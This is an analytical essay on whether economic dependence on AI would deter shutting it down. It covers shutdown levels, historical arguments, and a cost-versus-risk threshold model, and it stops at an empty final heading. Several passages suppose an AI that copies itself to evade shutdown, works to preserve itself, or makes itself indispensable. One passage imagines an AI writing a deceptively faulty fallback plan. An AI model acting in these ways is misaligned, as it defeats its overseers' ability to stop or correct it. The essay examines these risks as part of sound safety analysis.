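# Economic dependence on AI as an obstacle to shutting it down

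## What switching off an AI system involves

Switching off an AI system means deliberately stopping the computers that run it, or cutting off access for the people and programs that use it. Companies often do this on a small scale, as when they close an abusive user's account or retire an old version of a chatbot. The idea matters more in debates about the dangers of advanced AI. Some people fear that such systems could escape human control and do great harm, and others reply that people can switch off a dangerous system because they own, house and power the machines it runs on.

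In 2026, US President Donald Trump gave a cheerful description of switching off AI, quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026): "We'll have a little gear. Boom." A common objection is that by the time anyone wants to switch AI off, so much of the economy will depend on it that nobody will dare.

That answer is about cost and assumes that the AI can physically be stopped, as does everything below. Whether a capable system could evade a shutdown is a separate but real problem. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, using software tools) if the agent can set itself up on other computers faster than anyone can find it and order a stop.

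### How a provider runs a model, and how it stops one

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and its main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and it needs far less computing power than training. A company loads copies of the weights onto servers in data centers, and the copies handle requests at the same time.

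A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best-known providers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. More than one provider may hold copies of the same model. For example, Anthropic offers Fable 5, a model in its Claude family, through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own platform, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

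People use a model over a network through a web page or an app, while other companies' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). A firm can use an API to build a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model, and its customers may never learn which model it uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A provider can withdraw a model and keep the product running by putting another model behind the same chat window.

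A provider can stop a model in two ways. It can end inference, by halting the programs that run the copies or by turning off the servers. Or it can end access, by leaving the servers on and refusing requests from one account, many accounts, or everyone. In both cases the weights stay in storage, and the provider can load them again. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), one of several recent bills on the subject, lists the two as separate abilities that large providers would have to maintain, and would require a provider under a shutdown order to preserve the weights.

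Switching off an AI system is not technically hard for a company that controls its own servers. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as saying, "You literally unplug a cable." Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so every holder would have to stop their own.

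A shutdown also differs from an outage in that it is deliberate, whereas an outage is an accident, such as a faulty update or a failed network link. Customers may be unable to tell them apart at first, since both produce an error message. But engineers try to restore service during an outage, while in a shutdown they keep the system off until the reason for stopping has gone, which could take weeks or never happen. A shutdown can also come with warning, exemptions and a fallback, which may be another model, an older version, simpler software or manual work. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed incident-response plan for AI developers, describes an imaginary company that withdraws a dangerous model at once and gives its safety-critical customers priority in moving to weaker systems or human operators. Whether a real shutdown would go so smoothly depends on how much notice the provider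 gets.

### A ladder of shutdowns

*Deployment Corrections* sorts a developer's options by kind, from blocking individual users, to limiting what the model may do, to shutting it down completely. Colgan and colleagues sort options by who has to act, with the developer near the bottom and the electricity utility at the top. Sorting the options by how much they stop is the most useful for assessing cost.

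| Shutdown | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Some users, or one capability | The accounts or the type of request that the provider blocks | The same model, for everyone and everything else |
| One model | Products and programs that call that model and have no substitute ready | The provider's other models and all its rivals' |
| All of one provider's models | Its chat products, and other companies' software that relies on them | Other providers' models, older kinds of AI, ordinary software |
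| All frontier models | The most capable models of every provider | Smaller and older models, older kinds of AI, ordinary software |
| All AI | All of the above, plus fraud filters, spam filters, sales forecasts, speech recognition | Ordinary software: databases, websites, spreadsheets |
| Power to data centers | Everything those buildings compute, with AI or without | Phones, laptops and office servers, along with any AI small enough to run on them |

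A hypothetical bank illustrates the rungs. Its customer-service assistant sends each customer's message to a frontier model through an API. Its fraud check is a small program that uses an older kind of machine learning. The program was built from records of past card payments, and it can only give each new payment a suspicion score, which takes a fraction of a second. The bank keeps its accounts in a database that uses no AI. The fraud check and the database both run on servers that the bank rents from a cloud company.

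**A provider can cut off only some users or one capability.** If it closes a criminal's account or blocks one type of request, the bank will probably not notice, because its assistant will go on answering questions about mortgages. Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5 in mid-2026. When a safety filter flags a request as a hacking attempt, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. This might affect the bank's programmers, since Anthropic admits that the filter now flags more harmless coding work than before.

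Blocking the bank's own account would stop its assistant completely while every other bank carried on. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product called "Agent Kill Switch" that, as Axios reported, lets an operator halt a whole company's account in an emergency, or just a single agent, session or request. *Deployment Corrections* also proposes the reverse, a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who keep their access when the provider restricts everyone else.

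On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its frontier model Fable 5 and a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". All other Anthropic models stayed available. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

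If the bank's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that evening, unless the bank had set up another model as a backup. The other Claude models were still available to switch to. The shutdown would not have affected the fraud check or the accounts.

The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a leading model within hours. It's weaker evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. *Deployment Corrections* makes the same point about two earlier systems, the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft pulled after 16 hours, and the science model Galactica, which Meta pulled after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

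If all of one provider's models are switched off, a bank whose customer service assistant runs on one of them can't fall back on an older version from the same company. It has to move the assistant to a competitor, which requires a new contract, rewritten instructions to the model and a round of testing, or have staff answer the phones again. Every other firm that built on that provider faces the same problem on the same day, including firms that bought a chatbot or a coding tool from another vendor without knowing whose model it used.

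Some AI providers are also cloud companies, and they can stop their models without stopping their cloud services. If a bank rents its servers from Google and Google's models stop, the bank's database keeps running. People who picture "shutting down Google's AI" may well be picturing the cloud stopping too.

If **all frontier models** are switched off, neither the bank nor anyone else can get an equally good model from a competing provider. The bank can use a smaller or older model, perhaps an open-weight one on its own rented servers, or return to the sort of phone menu it had before. Its fraud check and accounts don't change. Several companies, in more than one country, have to act together to carry out the shutdown. They also need a fixed threshold, because once the best models are off, the next best become the frontier, and a rule covering only "the most capable" would then apply to those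 too, and so on. The US bill sets its threshold at systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, far more than a bank's fraud filter requires.

Campaigners for an AI off-switch mostly mean a way to restrict advanced systems. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that building an off-switch would not mean shutting down all AI development. He described it as the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict work on very powerful general systems if the political will exists. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* combines emergency procedures for advanced systems with a cap on computing power that, by its estimate, would leave 99% of useful AI development unaffected. That figure is the campaign group's own, and it measures development rather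 than use. A bank loses money when it can no longer use a model, and a small share of development could account for a large share of use.

If **all AI** is switched off, the bank loses its fraud check, but its database still records what is in every account. The bank can fall back on crude rules, such as refusing any foreign payment above a certain sum, which would annoy honest customers. It can let more payments through and accept more losses from theft. Or it can have staff check suspicious payments by hand, which is slow.

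This rung would be hard to enforce because there is no provider to contact. The fraud check is part of the bank's own software, and thousands of other firms have similar systems for forecasting sales or filtering spam. Somebody would have to decide how sophisticated a statistical formula must be to count as AI, then go from firm to firm. Thierry Poibeau, of the French National Centre for Scientific Research, made the general point in an AFP story published by RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), that there are enormous numbers of companies and services and nobody controls AI as a whole.

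It's also hard to see what danger would require switching off fraud filters. A program that scores card payments can't plan or write code. The fears behind the "just switch it off" exchange concern far more capable systems, and a government that wanted to stop those would have little reason to shut down the fraud filters too, unless it couldn't separate the two.

**Power to data centers.** Cutting the power shuts down everything the bank runs in the building, including its account records. Unless the bank has a second copy running elsewhere, customers can't see their balances or move money, and branches can't look up balances for them. Most of what is lost at this stage is ordinary computing. Other companies renting space in the building lose their systems too, even if they have never used AI.

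Colgan and colleagues rank disconnection from the electricity grid as the last step in a shutdown because it is the least precise and most disruptive. It may not work promptly, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Their study also suggests that a government could not switch off AI by cutting power to a few giant plants and nothing else. Serving a model takes so much less computing power than training it that the sites able to run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites able to create it. In one of the study's scenarios, a rogue agent runs on leased equipment in a shared data center.

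A hardware shutdown can be narrower than this, though. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that an operator can disconnect a single chip or a whole data center, and that the broader the cut, the more it may disrupt things that had no part in the incident. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could require a regular permission signal and stop working without it. If only specialised AI chips needed the signal, withholding it would stop the bank's assistant but not the database. The fraud check would probably keep running too, since a program that small can run on an ordinary processor.

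### One phrase for very different events

"Turning off AI" can therefore mean that a criminal loses an account or that a bank's customers can't see their balances. Public debate conflates these meanings. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that current kill-switch proposals are dangerously unclear about what the switch would shut off. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the metaphor itself is "reductive" because it boils so many interconnected technologies down to one switch.

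Opponents in this debate look further apart than they are because they have different kinds of shutdown in mind. When Trump talks about a little gear and a robot, he means one misbehaving machine, and for one machine he is roughly right. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that the costs of a shutdown would be "enormous", because cutting off computing power would also stop the legitimate work that businesses and public services had moved onto AI. He was describing one of the broadest shutdowns, in an economy much more automated than today's, so both can be correct. The dispute is about shutdowns of intermediate scope, which switch off a whole provider or all frontier models. A bank would then keep its accounts and its fraud check but lose its best models.

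## The argument that dependence will prevent a shutdown

The worry that people might become unable to give up their machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* describes machines, in apparent seriousness, as a new kingdom of life that is overtaking its makers, and it calls for every machine to be destroyed. Butler expects readers to reply that this is impossible. If it is, he writes, "the mischief is already done" and people have become the machines' servants.

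Butler returned to the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has abolished its advanced machines. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to abolish them. Its author imagines people suddenly losing every tool, lever and scrap of clothing, along with the knowledge needed to make more, and reckons that humanity would die out in six weeks. He also imagines the sudden loss of steam power alone, which is closer to the modern debate. He argues that people would not go back to the life they led before steam, because steam has allowed their numbers to grow. The effect, he says, would be as if the population had doubled overnight with no extra food.

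The treatise still favors a shutdown. It argues that waiting will only make the suffering worse, so people should accept it now. In the novel they do, after a civil war that halves the population. A novel isn't evidence of what a real society would bear, but this early version of the argument comes from a story in which the shutdown goes ahead.

Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, made a blunter version of the argument. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before he knew who had written it. Joy reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) because he saw some merit in its reasoning, though he called Kaczynski's actions murderous.

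Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. People let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Nobody decides to hand over power, and the machines don't seize it, but eventually keeping the system running takes decisions too complex for any human. At that point, he writes, "turning them off would amount to suicide." People in this scenario would starve without their machines, as Butler's would, and they would also not know how to run their society.

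Joy discussed these ideas with Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company. In response to Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seems to have found this reassuring, though it is close to how someone worried about dependence would describe the problem.

### How dependence builds up

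Dependence is one of at least six things that can make a system hard to shut down, and it does so by making people less willing to try. A system may also gain power too fast for anyone to react, conceal what it is doing, run in many places at once, defend itself, or spread by copying itself. Most of these other obstacles hinder people who are already trying to shut the system down.

Recent writers reach Kaczynski's conclusion from ordinary commercial incentives, starting with what each user gains by delegating. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series that gives its authors' views and not those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply makes the trades. If the AI reliably trades better than people, the second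 firm earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Neither firm wants to become dependent, but the careful one loses business until it copies the other. The example may not hold where AI still makes expensive mistakes, because the firm that checks its AI's work may then earn more.

Users then abandon the old way of working, sometimes before AI can replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for cases where firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. A bank that expects AI to answer all its customers within two years has little reason to train new staff for the job, and young people have little reason to apply. The bank can therefore lose its ability to serve customers without AI while the AI is still unreliable, and it then depends on the AI partly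 because it prepared for the change.

The pace of work also rises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "self-reinforcing dependence" in which AI-run operations set the tempo and everyone else needs more AI to keep up. In its account, AI starts with emails and office administration and ends up managing supply chains too large for any person to follow. Suppose the bank's customers begin using their own AI agents, which send it thousands of queries an hour. Clerks could then no longer replace the bank's assistant, even if the bank still employed all of them. The number of queries would have outgrown what people could handle without AI, just as Butler argued that the number of mouths to feed had outgrown what people could support without steam.

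Finally, people who benefit from AI defend it, because a shutdown would take away their livelihood, a service they use or a companion. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can use the money they make from AI to influence politics and public opinion. They also expect rules that limit AI to reduce its value, and the more a rule reduces that value, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

Those who defend keeping the AI may have a good case. In an example from MIRI, a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. If someone later proposes removing the AI, the hospital would have to let 100 people die each week whom it knows how to save. It can't present this as a return to the recent past, when saving 100 lives a week was respectable.

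The hospital's dependence on the AI is how many fewer lives it would save each week with its best alternative, which may be more or less than the 100 the AI added. If it can bring in another model that saves 190 lives a week, it depends on the first for only 10. But if no other model is available, and its doctors have lost the habit of working unaided and now save only 70, the dependence is 130 lives a week.

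Hendrycks and colleagues call the end point of growing dependence on AI "irreversible entanglement", when infrastructure and markets can no longer be separated from AI without a risk of collapse and people no longer have the skills to take over. They compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. They also argue that a military that gave up AI would be outmatched by one that kept it. This is harder to plan for than a bank's loss of AI, because a bank can keep spare staff while a government can't make its rivals give up AI too.

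This argument is a forecast, and neither paper measures how far dependence has gone or estimates what removing AI would cost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which humans lose power gradually, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The steps above make the same assumption. If progress stalled for a few years, or if a series of accidents made customers wary, firms would have the time and a motive to rebuild some of what they had let go.

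The technology scholar David Collingridge described the underlying timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, and MIRI has a version of it for AI. In that version, today's systems are too weak to threaten humanity, so it is too soon for a shutdown. Later systems may be strong enough, but reasonable-sounding experts will disagree about whether they are, and the cost of unplugging the best system rises with each generation.

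Two points make the dilemma less severe. Collingridge thought late control would be difficult and costly, but not impossible. People can also learn about some harms before they happen, because developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. However, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that these tests may miss behavior that appears only in real use.

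### The argument in four premises

Put together, these accounts amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AI will run functions that society cannot do without.
2. Stopping it will cause severe loss.
3. No substitute will be ready in time.
4. Those with the authority to stop it will not accept that loss in order to avoid an uncertain danger.

Therefore, a shutdown that is needed will not happen.

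The argument needs all four premises. Hospitals can't do without electricity, for example, but they can survive a power cut if they have a generator, so the first premise does little to support the conclusion without the third.

The meaning of "AI" can also easily shift between the first premise and the conclusion. In the premise it means a whole technology, but the thing someone wants to switch off may be a single model. A society that couldn't live without AI could still get rid of any particular model by moving its work to another. Butler's six-week estimate has the same weakness, since it assumes the loss of every tool in the world and so doesn't show what would follow from losing one steam engine.

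MIRI's essay offers some unintended support for this objection. It points out that AI makes switching systems easier, because AI can rebuild software and convert old data that programmers once had to move by hand. The essay uses this to explain why the best system will spread so quickly, but it also makes a system easier to leave, at least while there is another one to switch to. It helps much less if all frontier models have to stop at once, or if one model pulls far ahead of its rivals, which the essay notes is what every major AI company is trying to achieve. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for some shutdowns than for others.

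The smaller the loss described in the second premise, the more the argument relies on the fourth. If switching off AI would be suicide, as Kaczynski thought, hardly anyone would choose certain death over possible death, and the fourth premise adds little. If the loss would be a deep recession, a government could decide to bear it, so the argument needs a reason why it wouldn't. Weighing the losses from a shutdown against the chance of disaster is partly arithmetic, but the fourth premise is a prediction about whether officials would act on the result.

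The best historical illustration in MIRI's essay is from 1931, when the US government considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost output and put lives at risk. President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

This is some evidence of how much Americans already relied on electricity, but weaker evidence of how they would have behaved in danger, because the blackout would have been only a gesture. The essay concedes that a tribute is a weaker motive than survival, but argues that a threat motivates only people who believe in it. It considers what would happen if researchers discovered that turning off the internet for three days would make humanity safe. No authority has the trust of both left and right, or of the English-speaking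 countries, Europe, Russia and China together, and a proposal that would cause deaths and cost billions would soon attract organized opponents.

This argument is persuasive about a worldwide shutdown in response to a danger nobody can see, but less so about narrower shutdowns. The withdrawal of Fable 5 required an order from only one government, not a consensus among the great powers, although the model was too new for many customers to depend on it. Opinion might also shift quickly after a visible disaster, because experts could no longer argue the danger away.

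The fourth premise also assumes that the people who could stop the AI are the ones who would suffer from its loss. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an exception. Much of their paper is about "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it looks like a bid for dominance, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centers. The intended targets are projects to develop more powerful AI, not the services that banks and hospitals use, but a missile that hits a data center stops whatever is running there. A foreign government would hesitate to fire it out of fear of retaliation, and hardly at all out of concern for the people who use those services.

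Lawmakers have already taken the second premise seriously. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point to a clause in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement looks sensible, but it would also have given a hesitant company a respectable reason to delay a shutdown.

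### Impossible, or only harder

Writers on this subject often shift between the strong conclusion that dependence makes a needed shutdown impossible and the weaker one that it makes a shutdown later, narrower and more contested. Druzin and colleagues suggest both in a single sentence when they write that where AI is part of power grids, communication networks and global finance, shutting it down "may not be possible" without disrupting civilization. A shutdown that did such damage would still be possible, and whether anyone would accept the damage is a separate question.

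MIRI's essay comes closer to defending the strong conclusion. It accepts that people who say "we can just shut it all down" are technically right, since servers and power grids can be switched off. But it calls a fast, coordinated response to a rogue AI "realistically impossible", because governments would have to agree on it under great uncertainty and in very little time. The author expects failure unless the world builds coordination institutions it now lacks, and says the groundwork has to start now. The essay also says that MIRI's main aim is to persuade humanity to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control, which suggests that MIRI does not consider this hopeless.

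Sienicki and Sienicki defend the weak conclusion. They argue that an organization can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the machines, and still find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They say this outcome is "not inevitable", and that fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions can all make stopping easier. They focus on whether people can take back a delegated task in practice. For example, a hospital may have a contract that lets it drop its AI at any time, but that right is of little use if nobody on the staff can read a scan without the AI.

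Kulveit and colleagues make a larger claim and reach the strong conclusion by a different route. They fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to listen to them. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen, much as governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. In such a country most people might want a shutdown but lack the power to get one, so the cost of stopping would hardly matter.

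That fear concerns a much more automated world than today's, and even the paper says it is currently possible to intervene. It also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process. Its argument is therefore stronger as a warning about where delegation could lead than as a reason to think a particular model could not be withdrawn next year.

The weak conclusion is better supported than the strong one. The steps by which dependence builds up are good reason to expect the cost of a shutdown to rise, but not to think it must rise beyond what any society would accept. The strong conclusion requires assuming something like Kaczynski's scenario, in which machines do everything, or that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which governments no longer need their people.

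Even the weak conclusion is worrying. Suppose a government could stop a model in a day, but instead spends three weeks arguing with the companies that use it and then exempts hospitals, banks and the electricity grid. The model would keep running in the services society can least do without, where a dangerous system could do some of its worst damage. The three-week delay might not matter if the danger were a slow increase in fraud, but it could matter a great deal if the model were copying itself to other computers. And if dependence is still growing, each postponement makes the next attempt more expensive.

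### Dependence by accident and on purpose

Most of these writers describe dependence as an accident. Kaczynski describes people drifting into it. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute it to a long series of "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves some time or money. In MIRI's essay, humans hand over control voluntarily and enthusiastically.

Someone could also create dependence deliberately, as protection against a shutdown. A company already has a commercial reason to want customers who can't easily leave. It has a further reason if it expects trouble from regulators, because an official who would suspend a chatbot may hesitate to suspend the software that runs a hospital's wards. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits. Becoming indispensable might help them do that better than lobbying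 would, and it would look much like selling a good product.

An AI system might have a similar incentive. Druzin and colleagues summarize an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a superintelligent AI would try to preserve itself whatever its final goal, since it can't achieve a goal once switched off. Writers who take this seriously usually picture the AI disabling its off-switch or copying itself elsewhere. It could also make itself useful in as many important places as possible, which would attract less attention and break no rules. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that staying in operation could help a system complete its tasks, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

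An AI probably would not need to do much of this work itself. Companies are already using AI wherever they can for their own reasons, and a dangerous system that arrived later could take over the position its harmless predecessors had established. This is perhaps the more worrying possibility, because it requires no long-term scheming and would leave nothing suspicious to find, since every step would have been a purchase by a willing customer.

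Accidental and deliberate dependence look different when someone tries to reduce them. A hospital that has come to rely on one model by accident would probably welcome a fallback if somebody else paid for it, and an honest provider might help to set one up. A company that wanted the dependence to protect its model from a shutdown would have reasons to obstruct the work, for instance by making data hard to export or refusing to support a rival's model as a backup. An AI with the same aim could obstruct it less visibly. If the hospital asked it to write the emergency plan for working without AI, it could write a plan that looked thorough but failed when used. Staff could find that out in advance by switching the AI off for an afternoon and trying to follow the plan.

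## When the cost of a shutdown outweighs the danger

The cost of shutting down a model deters a government if the government would shut it down were doing so free, but leaves it running because of the cost. A government that thought the model was harmless would leave it on anyway, so even a cost of a trillion dollars would not deter it. If it was sure the model was about to start a war, it might shut the model down despite that cost. The political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence in much the same way in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), as making people believe that an act will cost them more than they can expect to gain from it.

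### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that disaster follows if the AI keeps running, and H the harm it would do, in dollars. Let e be the share of the risk that a shutdown removes, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it is completely effective. Let C be the cost of the shutdown, after people have switched to the best fallback they have. The shutdown is worth its cost if

p × e × H > C

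Dividing both sides by e × H gives the shutdown threshold, p*, which is the probability of disaster above which stopping pays:

p* = C / (e × H)

Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and a shutdown would halve the risk of it. A shutdown that costs $50 billion is worth it on expected value if the chance of disaster is above 1%, but if the cost rises to $1 trillion, the chance has to be above 20%.

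Weather forecasters have reasoned like this for a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces their "cost-loss model" to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. In the simplest version, someone can pay C to avoid a loss L, for instance by gritting a road before it freezes, and should do so when the chance of ice exceeds C/L. The AI version needs the extra term e because a shutdown may leave much of the danger in place. It is also weaker because there is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate p, whereas forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days.

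The cheaper a shutdown is, the less people have to agree about the danger before they can agree to shut down. If experts' estimates of the danger run from 0.5% to 10%, all of them should support a $5 billion shutdown, which has a threshold of 0.1%. They would split over the $50 billion shutdown, and all of them should oppose the $1 trillion one.

The formula also shows that the claim that dependence will prevent a needed shutdown can mean two things. The cost of a shutdown may have risen so far that it outweighs the danger, in which case even a careful and courageous official would leave the AI on. Or the danger may be above the threshold and officials may still fail to act, which is a problem better officials would solve.

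### How dependence moves the threshold

Suppose the cost of the $50 billion shutdown doubles every year as more businesses rely on the model. If nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 1% to 2% after one year and to 32% after five. A government that puts the danger at 5% would have good reason to stop the model after two years, when the threshold is 4%, but not after three, when it is 8%, even though the model is no safer. After seven years the threshold is 128%, so the shutdown would not be worth its cost even if disaster were certain.

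But H would probably grow along with C, because an AI that runs payments and power stations can do more damage than one that drafts letters. If both doubled every year, the threshold would stay at 1%. The danger p may also rise as models become more capable. Dependence makes a shutdown harder to justify only where the cost of stopping grows faster than the expected harm of carrying on. That seems likely for a writing assistant, which would be inconvenient to lose but doesn't become more dangerous as more people use it. It is much less clear for a system that controls the electricity grid.

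Choosing a narrower shutdown lowers C, but usually lowers e as well. If withdrawing one model costs $50 billion and removes 30% of the risk of the $10 trillion disaster, the threshold is about 1.7%. If stopping all frontier models costs $1 trillion and removes 90% of the risk, the threshold is about 11%. The table shows the expected gain from each shutdown after subtracting its cost.

| Chance of disaster | Stop one model | Stop all frontier models |
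|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$20 billion | −$910 billion |
| 5% | +$100 billion | −$550 billion |
| 14% | +$370 billion | +$260 billion |
| 20% | +$550 billion | +$800 billion |

At 14%, the broad shutdown is better than doing nothing, but the narrow one is better still. The broad shutdown is the best option only above about 16%, where the extra risk it removes is worth the extra $950 billion.

A narrow shutdown can also waste money. If customers move to a rival's equally dangerous model, withdrawing the first model might remove only 2% of the risk. The threshold for the narrow shutdown would then be 25%, higher than for the broad one, even though it costs a twentieth as much.

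### When the disaster is extinction

If the harm H is large enough, almost any probability of it seems to justify a shutdown. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, give rough dollar estimates for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, including $487 trillion to $600 trillion for human extinction. At the middle of that range, a $1 trillion shutdown that halved the risk would be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above about 0.4%.

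Stix and colleagues also estimate the cost of a very broad shutdown. In a story by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, humanity has to physically stop a web of automated companies, and the best outcome is "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Stix and colleagues compare this to the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% in three years, and estimate a cost of $16.7 trillion. That would put the threshold at about 6%. They call the cost estimate extremely conservative because the story describes decades of hardship. If output stayed that low for ten years, the cost would be $167 trillion and the threshold about 61%.

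By this arithmetic, humanity should accept a 60% chance of extinction to avoid a ten-year depression. Few people would agree, and the fault lies in the value assigned to H, which is roughly $68,000 for each person now alive and nothing for anyone who might be born later. If H were ten times larger, the threshold would fall back to 6%. People who count all future generations can make H so large that the threshold is practically zero, but then a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would be enough to justify shutting down AI and many biology laboratories. A similar chance that AI would one day prevent some other extinction would also be enough to justify keeping it running.

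The level of danger that justifies stopping AI can be low but still above zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the risk of extinction against the very rapid growth that advanced AI might bring. In one case, it assumes a 0.003% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over, and a further chance fifty years later because people can't correct the AI. Accepting these risks is worthwhile only if the probability of the later extinction is below 1.2%. The calculation is about whether to have such AI at all, so stopping would mean giving up an enormous amount of future wealth, but a danger of a few percent is still too high.

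### False alarms

Acting on small probabilities means being wrong most of the time. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose village stops believing his alarms. Each alarm costs six villagers a total of $60 in lost work, while a wolf would eat three sheep worth a total of $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false even if he judged the chances perfectly. The villagers in the fable stopped believing him at a false alarm rate of about 67%.

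If a government shuts down models whenever the danger is 2%, and each shutdown costs $50 billion, a hundred shutdowns will cost $5 trillion and on average prevent $10 trillion of harm. The benefit is twice the cost, but in about 98 of those shutdowns the model would have caused no harm, and it's hard to imagine a government staying in power through even ten of them.

Forecasters can respond by warning less often. Roulston and Smith assume that people heed more warnings when fewer are false. In one simple version, where protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the best policy is to warn only when the probability reaches about 58%, though the ordinary formula would give a threshold near zero. Britain's Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But waiting cuts the average cost by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false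 alarms. AI disasters probably resemble this case, so a regulator that waited until it was nearly sure would gain little, because it would rarely reach that level of confidence.

False alarms can make people less willing to shut down an AI model the next time they are warned. A correct alarm can have the same effect, because nobody sees what the model would have done if it had kept running. But a false alarm can also serve as a rehearsal. A bank that has lost its AI assistant once is likely to have a backup ready, which makes the next shutdown less disruptive.

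### Stopping for long enough to find out

A short stop can be worth its cost when a long one is not, because engineers may learn something while the model is off. Suppose a long shutdown would cost $1 trillion and, if the model is dangerous, avoid $5 trillion of expected harm. If the chance of danger is 10%, half the threshold for a shutdown, the government should leave the model on. Now suppose a two-week stop would cost $50 billion and let engineers establish for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the government orders the long shutdown, for a gain of $4 trillion. If not, the model goes back on. A 10% chance of gaining $4 trillion is worth $400 billion, which is more than the stop costs.

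The short shutdown would cost $50 billion, and its expected gain is a tenth of $4 trillion, or $400 billion. It would be better than leaving the model on if the danger were above 1.25%, compared with 20% for the long shutdown. Two weeks is a realistic length, since Fable 5 was off for nineteen days.

Real tests are less reliable than this. If the engineers caught only half of dangerous models and wrongly judged one safe model in ten to be dangerous, the net gain would shrink from $350 billion to $60 billion. The gain also depends on the tests requiring a shutdown. If engineers could run the same tests on a private copy while the model kept serving customers, the $50 billion would buy only two weeks of reduced risk. That might still be worthwhile if the model were actively spreading, but not if the feared disaster were years away.

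### Shutdowns that cost lives

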